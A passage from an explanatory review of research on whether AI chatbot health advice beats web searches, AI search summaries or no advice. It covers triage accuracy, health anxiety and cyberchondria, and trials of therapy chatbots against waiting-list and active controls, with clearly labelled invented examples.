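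In their public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions, but not for choosing care, where the groups did about equally well. The trial also can't separate the effect of searching from that of people's own judgement, because the control group could use either. Many participants ended up on the NHS website, which made the search baseline strong. People in countries without a trusted public website might do worse with a search, and the same chatbot would then compare more favourably.

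### Would newer models do better?

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones would almost certainly do better on the scenarios without a user involved. But the old models had already scored 95% on naming conditions when working alone, so more medical knowledge could add little there. Any large improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example from asking better questions and making the main recommendation harder to miss. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

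Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the conversational problem persists. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message and turn out to be potentially serious. In one, a vomiting patient blames food poisoning and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In July 2026 they sent the cases to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines.

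Many of those first replies also contained sensible questions and warnings, and the models corrected a patient's dangerous plan in 8 of the 9 conversations where one came up. But a sick, tired person might read the part about bland food and close the app. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice, no first reply gave home-care advice too early, which suggests developers could fix part of the problem with a small change. Users might welcome it, since *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several turns. However, Hua and colleagues chose four cases to demonstrate a weakness and used scripted patients, so their results can't show how often real users would be misled, or whether they would do better with a search.

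A larger trial has collected data that could help answer the objection. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults and randomly assigned them to use a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM. Each person read one of 48 vignettes, answered without help, used the assigned tool and answered again. This design combines the random assignment of the Oxford trial with the before-and-after answers in Levine and Mehrotra's study. The trial finished in July 2025, according to its registry entry, but no results appear to have been published.

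When the results appear, one feature of the design will need checking. The researchers planned to exclude people who finished too quickly, but the cutoff was 180 seconds in the search group and 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. Someone who took four minutes would be included in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. If people who finish quickly are also careless, the stricter cutoff could make the DeepSeek group look more accurate than it was. Using an LLM may take longer, which would justify some difference, but an analysis that included everyone would show whether the different cutoffs affected the results.

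Two other registered trials will help less. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting people to test a structured chatbot interface meant to handle incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misread advice. It compares this interface with a standard one, so it could show that the new one is better, but not whether either is better than a web search. Guangzhou Medical University's *AI in Respiratory Disease Prevention, Diagnosis, and Triage* compares an LLM with traditional online tools, but it again uses GPT-4o.

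Current chatbots could plausibly lead people to better or worse decisions than a web search would, but neither possibility has been tested yet.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Most studies of chatbots and search engines compare what each source provides without involving users, and chatbots usually do better. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) tested four search engines and seven LLMs on 150 questions from a research collection on health misinformation. The search engines answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly and the LLMs about 80%, although the LLMs' accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Giving the LLMs search results improved the smaller models' accuracy by up to 30%.

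Reviews and smaller studies have found similar results. In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026), experts gave LLM answers a median quality score of 4.0, compared with 3.5 for search-engine answers. *Dr. Google vs. Dr. ChatGPT in Online Health Self-Consultation* (2026), a review of 63 studies, concluded that ChatGPT was consistently more accurate than Google Search. It also estimated that 31% to 45% of ChatGPT's references were hallucinated, and that only about 40% of its answers made clear what the reader should do. Google's results were more fragmented and more commercial, but easier to trace to a source.

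A source with a higher share of correct answers doesn't necessarily do less harm, because search engines and chatbots fail in different ways. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that search engines often lost marks because many of the results didn't answer the question. Such pages are less likely to mislead a reader than a confident wrong answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of 100 questions, a search engine gives 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 unhelpful pages, while a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The chatbot is right more often, but it is also wrong twice as often. The search engine may be safer if people who land on an unhelpful page keep looking until they find a good answer, but the chatbot may be safer if they give up.

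People can also do better with an AI tool than the tool does alone. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use Google or Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. The eight tasks involved finding health services and benefits, such as a nearby mental health centre or the rules for a travel allowance. None involved interpreting a symptom or judging its urgency.

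Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks, including naming the right service for an aged care application (84% against 58%). The other six tasks showed no clear difference, though Google users were somewhat more likely to find a correct phone number for the allowance (79% against 64%) and the mental health centre (69% against 53%). The scoring may have favoured Copilot, because it gave credit for correct information and deducted nothing for errors, and Copilot users wrote much longer answers, perhaps by pasting in its replies.

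Copilot alone had scored only 58.2% when the researchers pasted in the same tasks two months earlier. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people did much worse than the models did alone. Simmich and colleagues suggest that their participants may have done better because they checked the sources or asked follow-up questions, though the earlier test was small and Copilot may have improved in the meantime. The type of task could also explain some of the difference. Participants could check a phone number or an eligibility rule on a government website in a minute, but no such page can confirm whether someone's headache is dangerous. A mistake about a phone number also usually leads only to another call, while a mistake about a headache can delay care by a night.

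### When the search engine answers with AI

A person who searches Google for a health question is now likely to see AI advice first. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its Gemini model, appear above the ordinary links. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and were often longer than a typical search, so the rate for searches of two or three words may be lower.

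In the audit, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them, after correcting for errors in their automated checker. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. Among overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% cited no sources, compared with 6.4% of those for low-risk questions.

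The accuracy of the overviews was unrelated to how well their sources supported them, so poor citations don't prove that the advice was wrong. To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The overviews received 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which includes covering key steps and warning signs. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it.

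These scores use a perfect answer as the baseline. Agnoli and colleagues didn't mark the ordinary links against the same criteria, so the scores can't show whether searchers were better off before AI Overviews. The audit does compare the sources. Only 44.4% of the top five links were also cited in the overviews, which relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on academic and government sites. The pages the overviews cited scored lower on four of six measures of credibility. Those measures include whether a page names a qualified author and gives a date, so a page can score badly and still be correct.

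An incomplete summary matters more if people read nothing else. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI Overview click on fewer links and rarely check it against its sources. If the summary omits a warning sign, they may never reach a page that includes it. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a summary can also hide disagreement between sources that a reader might notice when comparing several links.

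AI summaries also change what it means to compare a chatbot with a search. Let *q* be the share of searchers who act on the AI summary, and suppose the rest rely on the links. The risk from searching is then

r(search) = *q* × r(summary) + (1 − *q*) × r(links)

Suppose that, among 1,000 people with some other urgent problem, a chatbot would lead to 30 bad outcomes, an AI summary to 30 and the links to 20 (these numbers are also invented). Before AI summaries, the chatbot would have led to 10 more bad outcomes than searching. If 80% of searchers now act on the summary and the rest use the links, searching leads to 28 bad outcomes, and the chatbot leads to only 2 more. The chatbot looks much less harmful than before only because searching has become more dangerous. If the summary were safer than both the chatbot and the links, with 10 bad outcomes, searching would lead to 12, and the same chatbot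 would look worse than before, with 18 more bad outcomes than searching.

Earlier trials mostly avoided this problem. AI summaries were in limited use when Bean and colleagues ran theirs. Simmich and colleagues recruited people just after Google introduced AI Overviews across Australia. Only logged-in users could see the overviews then, so the researchers told the search group to use a private browser window, but they couldn't check whether everyone did.

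A new trial would have to either leave the AI summaries in the search results, to compare a chatbot with searching as most people now experience it, or hide them, to compare AI advice with web pages. The two comparisons could give different answers, and neither would cover people who go straight to a site such as the NHS website, as some of the Oxford control group did.

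## Does AI advice cause more health anxiety than a web search?

Even correct advice can do harm if it leaves a healthy person frightened. Web searches can have this effect, and nobody yet knows whether chatbots frighten people more or less. Searching makes some people more anxious and others less, and the best studies found little change on average. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine and measured their anxiety afterwards.

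### Measuring cyberchondria

Cyberchondria is repeated or excessive online health searching that goes with rising distress. The media popularised the word around 2001, according to Martino, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberchondria and complexity*. Most researchers measure it with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire from 2014 with 33 items. People answer each item on a five-point scale, so the total runs from 33 to 165. *Health Literacy and Sociodemographic Determinants of Cyberchondria* lists the five parts:

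- compulsion (8 items): searches that interrupt other activities
- distress (8 items): worry or panic because of searching
- excessiveness (8 items): repeated searches for the same thing
- reassurance (6 items): wanting a doctor's opinion on what one has found
- mistrust (3 items): trusting one's own research over a doctor

The mistrust items may measure something different from the rest, and *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale* describes a 12-item version that leaves them out.

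The scale has two drawbacks for comparing chatbots with web searches. Its items are about internet searches, so people who take their worries to a chatbot instead might score lower without being any calmer. Cyberchondria is also harmful by definition, so someone who searches every day and feels better for it doesn't have it. Studies of cyberchondria can therefore show how much searching harms some people, but not whether it does more harm than good overall.

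### From a headache to a brain tumour

*Cyberchondria* (2009), by the Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz, is the best-known study of how searches become alarming. They analysed 11 months of logs from people who had agreed to share their browsing data, and found 11,158 sessions that included a search for one of 12 common symptoms. They counted an "escalation" when a later search in the session named a serious illness linked to the symptom or used more alarming words, such as "severe chest pain".

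By this automated count, 5.3% of sessions escalated and 7.4% moved on to a common, mostly harmless explanation. But the software missed many cases. The researchers read 250 of the sessions in neither group and found a serious illness in 31%, which would bring the total to about a third of all sessions. In some of these, the person had typed the illness before the symptom or together with it, so they may have been worried before seeing any results. Without those sessions, the share is about 20%.

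These figures come from logs of what people typed, so they don't measure anxiety. The list of serious illnesses also included asthma and anaemia, so not every escalation was to a rare disease.

White and Horvitz also looked at what people were likely to read. For each of three symptoms, they counted how often web pages mentioned a serious cause and two that are more common. The table gives the serious cause's share of those mentions. ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) is a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles.

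| Symptom and serious cause | Large sample of web pages | Top ten search results | Top ten results on a health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, while headaches are extremely common, so even 3% greatly overstates the danger. There is more to write about brain tumours than about caffeine withdrawal, and the search engine's ranking then exaggerated the imbalance. White and Horvitz suspected, but did not test, that worried people click on alarming pages and that the search engine moves those pages up because it treats clicks as a sign of relevance.

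People can also misread search results. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, 78% said they had at some point taken the order of the results as a sign of which illness was more likely.

The table's data come from one search engine and are nearly two decades old, so today's results may be more or less alarming. But the same queries on a specialist health site produced almost none of the distortion, which suggests that which pages a search returns matters more than looking online in itself.

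### Why a strong correlation doesn't settle the matter

People with more cyberchondria also tend to have more health anxiety, a general tendency to worry about being ill. In *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) pooled 12 samples and found a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure is corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. The uncorrected correlations in the individual samples ranged from 0.51 to 0.67.

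The relationship between searching and health anxiety is strong, but it would appear even if searching had no effect on anxiety, because anxious people search more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are anxious about their health, and 60 of them search for symptoms in a given month. Of the 900 calmer people, 180 search. Then 25% of the searchers are anxious (60 of 240), compared with about 5% of the others (40 of 760), even if searching made nobody more anxious.

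Some of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. The distress items on the cyberchondria scale measure anxiety after searching, and a generally anxious person will probably score high on them. Of the scale's five parts, distress had the strongest correlation with health anxiety (0.66). But overlap can't explain the whole correlation, because excessiveness, which is about repeated searching, was almost as strongly correlated (0.59). In studies where people just reported how often or how long they searched, the correlations were mostly moderate.

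Longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, are better at showing whether searching or health anxiety comes first, but they are rare. Almost 90% of the about 40 studies reviewed in Miezah, Adzakpa and colleagues (2026), *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Cyberchondria*, surveyed people only once. Martino and colleagues cite longitudinal research in which searching and health anxiety reinforced each other, so each may contribute to the other.

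Schenkel and colleagues describe a trial of online therapy for health anxiety, with some evidence that searching contributes to the anxiety. The therapy included exercises to reduce searching. Cyberchondria fell more in the treated group than in the control group, and this drop statistically accounted for part of the improvement in health anxiety. But the therapy also taught other ways of coping, which may have reduced both cyberchondria and health anxiety.

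### Anxiety before and after a search

Experiments and before-and-after studies have found less harm than the correlation might suggest. Levine and Mehrotra also asked their participants how anxious the imagined symptoms would make them. The average was 3.3 out of 5 both before and after searching. However, the study had no control group, and imagining a relative's illness is much less frightening than having a lump yourself. Some participants may also have become more anxious and others less, leaving the average unchanged, as happened with their decisions about care.

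Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) studied people with real symptoms in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*. They randomly assigned 300 patients with new, less urgent complaints in two Baltimore emergency departments to one of three groups. One group searched Google with its health features, such as panels of physician-reviewed information, another searched Google without them, and the third didn't search. Patients rated their anxiety from 0 (calm) to 30 (anxious) before the search and again after seeing a clinician.

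| Group | Median anxiety before | Median anxiety after |
|---|---|---|
| Google with health features | 25 | 15 |
| Google without health features | 20 | 20 |
| No search | 25 | 15 |

Martin and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, concluded that searching did not increase anxiety. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* (2026), a review, emphasizes the significantly lower anxiety in people who didn't search or who had the health features. The table seems to support this, but the researchers compared each group only with its own starting point, and the group that searched without the health features started out less anxious. The trial therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that plain search results kept some people worried. Searches lasted only about four minutes, and nearly half of the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived. Patients also gave their second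 rating after seeing a clinician, which may have reduced their anxiety more than any search could have raised it.

Schenkel and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Singh and Brown in which people whose searches escalated ended up more anxious than those whose searches didn't, whatever their level of health anxiety beforehand. About 60% of participants had at least one search that escalated. People with high health anxiety were more likely to escalate, so the people most at risk may have made the most harmful searches.

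Surveys that ask people to recall how searching made them feel give very different results depending on who answers. In White and Horvitz (2009), *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, 38.5% of the Microsoft employees surveyed said that searching had at some time made them more anxious about a condition, and 50.3% said it had made them less anxious. Among those who called themselves hypochondriacs, 67% said more anxious and 32% said less, but there were only 18 of them. Jungmann and Dessauer (2025), in *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents*, surveyed 132 German teenagers who searched for health topics. After searching, 52% reported worry, 37% anxiety and 30% relief, and many chose more than one answer.

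Surveys of clinic patients can make searching look worse than it is. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a review, describes a survey at a gastroenterology clinic in which 21% of the patients who had searched reported more anxiety, 2% less and 77% no change. According to the review, people who were calmed by a search may have stayed home, so the survey would have missed them.

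### What chatbot users report

There is much less evidence on chatbots. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), several people prone to health anxiety said that web searches had frightened them and that AI gave them a better sense of proportion. One said, "After asking AI, I felt calmer." Others, who tended to put off seeing a doctor, said that AI had persuaded them to take a symptom seriously. These accounts show that AI advice can calm some people and usefully worry others, but not how often either happens. The interviewees were also comparing AI with searches they remembered, which may have been their most distressing ones.

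*Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026), a survey in Poland, found that people who trusted AI more reported a smaller rise in anxiety (a correlation of −0.54). Trusted answers may reassure people, or people may distrust answers that frighten them. The survey measured trust and anxiety at the same time, with one question each, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Warnings that chatbots increase health anxiety are no better supported. Martino and colleagues suggest that AI tools may raise anxiety by naming rare or severe diagnoses. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Saudi survey, argues that open-ended conversation encourages people to keep asking questions. Neither measured the effect. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet that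 generative AI causes cyberchondria.

### One calm answer or twenty

There are good reasons to expect a chatbot to cause less anxiety than a web search. It can put the likely causes first, say how unlikely the serious ones are, and take account of the person's age and other symptoms. In 2009, White and Horvitz recommended much the same for search engines, which they wanted to recognise when someone was trying to diagnose a symptom, list the possible illnesses in order of likelihood, and show how common each one was. A single tailored answer could also replace a long search through web pages. In White and Horvitz's logs, sessions that escalated lasted 63 minutes on average and contained about 25 searches, though not all of these were about health.

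AI advice might instead cause more anxiety than a web search. Schenkel and colleagues describe health searching as a safety behaviour, something people do to relieve anxiety that ends up maintaining it. When a search brings relief, the person learns to search again at the next twinge. Relief that comes only some of the time can make the habit harder to break. A chatbot is always available to answer the same question again, and its answer may change. An anxious user who gets a reassuring answer one day and a less reassuring one the next has a reason to keep asking.

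Both predictions could be right, because one is about a single evening and the other is about months of use. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that a woman searches the web for her symptoms one evening a month and worries for six hours each time. With a chatbot she worries for half an hour each time, but she asks it 20 times a month. The chatbot cuts her worry per occasion by more than 90%, yet her monthly total rises from 6 hours to 10. She would worry less overall with the chatbot only if she used it fewer than 12 times a month.

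In this example, a study that measured anxiety after one conversation would find the chatbot far better. To detect the rise, researchers would have to follow people for weeks and count how often they asked. They would also need to recruit enough people with health anxiety, because an average over mostly calm users could hide serious harm to a few.

### The price of caution

Developers who tune a chatbot to avoid under-triage may make it more frightening. In the earlier example of 1,000 askers, the cautious Tool A caused about 93 more needless visits than Tool B for each extra emergency it caught. That calculation assumed that everyone followed the advice. Someone who is told at night to go to hospital but stays home doesn't add to the number of visits, but may lie awake worrying. Each extra emergency caught therefore comes with about 93 more false alarms, which can lead to a wasted trip,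 a bad night or both.

Caution also affects which illnesses a chatbot mentions. White and Horvitz asked the 198 employees whose searches had made them more anxious what about the pages had upset them. People could give several reasons. The most common, given by 64%, was that the pages mentioned serious explanations. Words such as "fatal" or "life-threatening" were blamed by 41%, and 36% said that the pages offered few or no harmless explanations. A chatbot that names every dangerous possibility to be safe will reproduce the problem of mentioning serious explanations, even if it never tells anyone to go to hospital.

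Better wording could prevent some of this anxiety. A reply to someone with an ordinary headache could say that most headaches are harmless but that one which reaches full strength within seconds needs emergency care. This would warn the reader without suggesting that they have a brain haemorrhage. But a calmer tone might also make someone with a real emergency less likely to seek care, so a developer would have to test the effect on both groups.

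Some anxiety is useful. Before searching, Levine and Mehrotra's participants rated their anxiety at an average of 3.9 for the emergencies and 2.6 for the self-care cases, so their worry already partly tracked the danger. Advice that made people less anxious about emergencies could do harm, while the same effect in self-care cases would mostly do good. Researchers can't distinguish these effects using a single average for all users.

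### More anxious than after what?

Whether a chatbot adds to a person's anxiety depends on what they would have done instead. Suppose a man's eyelid has been twitching for two days, which is nearly always harmless. He asks a chatbot, which mentions ALS but says it is very unlikely, and he goes to bed with a worry score of 4 out of 10. This score and the others in the table are invented.

| What he would have done otherwise | Worry at bedtime without the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
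|---|---|---|
| Ignored the twitch | 2 | +2 |
| Searched the web all evening | 7 | −3 |
| Booked a doctor's appointment for next week | 5 | −1 |

If a man who asks a chatbot about a twitch would otherwise have ignored it, the chatbot has introduced him to a disease he had never thought about, but if he would otherwise have spent the evening searching the web, it has spared him a good deal of worry. A survey question about only whether the chatbot had made him anxious would get the same answer in every case, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

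The last row covers only one night. A doctor may end the worry altogether by examining the eyelid, which a chatbot can't do. Among the Microsoft employees, 122 said something they read online had led them to make an appointment they would not otherwise have made, and 73% of these said they learned at the appointment that their worries were unjustified. White and Horvitz concluded that only about one in four had a condition that warranted the visit. But the question was about reassurance, so some of the other 27% may have been healthy people who remained worried.

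For someone with severe health anxiety, the alternative to a chatbot may be repeated visits to doctors. Martino and colleagues cite Polish data showing that people with worse cyberchondria used family doctors, emergency services and hospitals more, even after allowing for differences in their health. Repeated visits can lead to unnecessary tests, false positives and treatment that does more harm than good. A chatbot that replaced some visits could spare the patient those risks and free appointments for other people. But it could also delay the visit at which a doctor recognises that the anxiety itself needs treatment.

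## Is AI advice better than no advice at all?

A person who gets no advice may do nothing about a symptom, decide alone what to do, or wait for care that comes late. AI advice could help most when people would otherwise do nothing about a serious illness. There is little evidence that it improves on people's own judgement about physical symptoms. The evidence is stronger for mild or moderate depression, where trials of therapy chatbots have found a short-term benefit, though its size is uncertain.

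### Doing nothing and deciding alone

*First, do NOHARM* estimated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of its cases. But many people who get no advice still go to hospital because they can tell that something is badly wrong.

*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people judge urgency by themselves. The researchers recruited 91 US adults with no professional medical background through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers, with medical terms put into plain English, and chose emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care for each one. The researchers compared the answers with the audit's results for 15 checkers.

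| | Laypeople | Symptom checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60.9% | 58.0% |
| Emergencies recognised | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Non-emergencies recognised | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Self-care cases recognised | 46.7% | 30.6% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 4.1% | 24.7% |

Overall accuracy was about the same, but the checkers caught more emergencies and raised far more false alarms. Suppose these rates applied to the 1,000 invented askers, 20 of whom have an emergency, and that everyone followed the advice. If the 20 would otherwise do nothing, an average checker gets about 16 to emergency care. If they would otherwise use their own judgement, 13 or 14 would go anyway, so the checker adds only two or three. It also sends about 144 more people to emergency care who need only self-care, or about 55 for each extra emergency caught.

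Both people and checkers varied widely around these averages. Eleven of the 91 participants recognised emergencies less reliably than the worst checker did. Each of the four best checkers was at least as accurate overall as 94% of participants. A good tool could therefore help most people a little, though it could help a few much more.

The participants may have judged the vignettes more carefully than they would judge their own symptoms, since they earned a bonus for scoring at least 58%. Schmieding and colleagues also point out that reading the words "back pain" is very different from having it. People in real pain might be more cautious, or they might talk themselves out of worrying.

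The study did not include chatbots. The later review by Kopka and colleagues found that early LLMs were about as good as laypeople at recognising emergencies. The Oxford trial showed that much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach its user.

### Why nothing is often hard to beat

Many illnesses get better without treatment. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* describes an analysis of trials that compared groups given a treatment, a placebo or nothing. Changes that would have happened anyway accounted for 45% of the treatment effect for nausea, 35% for depression and 25% for acute pain. A person who asks a chatbot about nausea and feels better the next day may therefore credit it with a recovery it didn't cause.

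When most people recover anyway, advice can prevent few bad outcomes but still has many chances to cause them, for example by recommending a drug with a dangerous side effect. Let *p* be the share of people with a serious illness, *b* the share of those people whom the advice saves from a bad outcome, and *c* the share of everyone else to whom it causes an equally bad one. The advice does more good than harm if

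*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose two of 1,000 people with a cough have a serious illness, and the advice saves half of those with a serious illness and harms 1% of the rest (all invented numbers). It saves one person and harms about ten, so the group would be better off with no advice. By the population figures given earlier, about 116 of 1,000 people with a headache that came on within seconds have an underlying disease. At the same rates, the advice saves 58 people and harms about nine.

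Of 1,000 people with a cough, doing nothing works for 998 and may kill the other two. A person can't tell in advance which group they are in, so doing nothing is a good baseline on average but a terrible one in rare cases. The most useful advice about a common symptom may therefore be a short list of warning signs, which can alert the few people in danger without giving everyone else unnecessary treatment.

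### Waiting for therapy

For people waiting for care, the best evidence comes from mental health, where researchers have randomly assigned people to use a therapy chatbot or to wait, so they can measure the difference. However, a therapy chatbot offers weeks of conversation and exercises, which is more than the advice most people get from a chatbot.

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI therapy chatbot to be tested in a clinical trial. Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety.

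These percentages describe how much the users changed, but the people on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, gives both groups' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, the average score had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 points on the waiting list. The waiting list group therefore improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, and Therabot's benefit over waiting was about 3.7 points.

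That difference is still meaningful. The effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores, was 0.84 for anxiety after four weeks. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms, so their hopes for it may have influenced their answers.

Staff also reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them, a protection that ordinary chatbot users lack. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore compared a supervised chatbot with waiting, and an unsupervised chatbot might do less good or more harm.

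Jacobson says the results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so the comparison is with other studies, whose patients and control groups may have differed.

### How a waiting list can inflate the benefit

Trials of human therapists show how much the choice of control group can matter. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials. Therapy had an effect size of 0.95 compared with a waiting list and 0.63 compared with usual care, the care patients would ordinarily get. People who received therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. The effect sizes differed mainly because people on waiting lists improved less (0.37) than people in usual care (0.64).

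Part of that gap is expected, because usual care can include real help, such as visits to a family doctor. But waiting may also hold people back. Cuijpers and colleagues mention the suggestion that people on a waiting list put off making changes until treatment starts. Someone who expects to see a therapist in two months may put off taking up running or confiding in a friend.

Comparing a waiting list with no treatment separates these explanations better. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* (2025) combined trials of school programmes to prevent anxiety and depression. In trials of programmes aimed at selected groups, pupils who got no intervention ended up less anxious than pupils on a waiting list, with an effect size of 0.37. If the same were true of adults with anxiety, a chatbot that did no good would appear to have an effect of 0.37 compared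 with a waiting list.

If Therabot's effect on anxiety shrank by the same proportion as the effect of human therapy on depression, it would fall from 0.84 to about 0.56, which would still be worth having. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a result about human therapy for depression to a chatbot treating anxiety.

A waiting list is a fair baseline for someone who is on one, because the slower improvement is part of the situation the chatbot would change. But the trial's wait lasted only weeks. National Elf Service cites the head of an English mental health trust, who told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. For someone who isn't due to receive therapy, the trial may overstate how much a chatbot would help.

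### Chatbots against other kinds of help

In its summary of the Therabot trial, Dartmouth calls for research with an active control, a group that gets some other form of help. Two trials published in 2026 had such a group, and in both the therapy chatbot showed no benefit over the alternative.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. After three weeks, ChatMind had reduced PHQ-9 depression scores compared with no intervention, with an effect size of 0.47. The effect size for ChatGPT was 0.44, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

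The same therapy chatbot therefore looks moderately effective compared with no intervention, but no better than a free general chatbot. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots. Its "no intervention" group was also close to a waiting list, because the researchers promised everyone access to ChatMind afterwards. They told this group not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime, which people might well have done otherwise.

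McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared an AI app with a digital workbook. Both covered the same course of CBT, a common therapy that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers, some of whom work for the app's maker, Limbic, randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use one or the other for six weeks. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether both tools helped or people simply got better with time.

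From research on human therapists, we would expect chatbots to have larger effects in trials with waiting lists than in trials with active controls. Three recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, do not clearly show this. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the expected pattern for anxiety and the reverse for depression. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found the reverse for depression. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found effects 0.20 larger against passive controls, such as waiting lists. None of these differences was statistically significant.

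| Treatment and outcome | Effect against waiting or no treatment | Effect against another form of help |
|---|---|---|
| Human therapy, depression (Cuijpers and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Therabot, anxiety | 0.84 | Not tested |
| ChatMind, depression (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.47 | About 0 |
| CBT chatbots, depression (Gong and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| CBT chatbots, anxiety (Gong and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
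| Mostly older CBT chatbots, depression (Hang and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The meta-analyses compare different trials, so the chatbots and the patients vary along with the control groups. "Active control" is also a loose category. Gong and colleagues include everything from rival treatments to "attention" controls, which give people something to do but no therapy. The trial by Kuta and colleagues isolates the effect of the control group better because it uses the same chatbot, patients and questionnaires in both comparisons. But it is one small trial, so it is still unclear how much waiting lists inflate chatbots' results.

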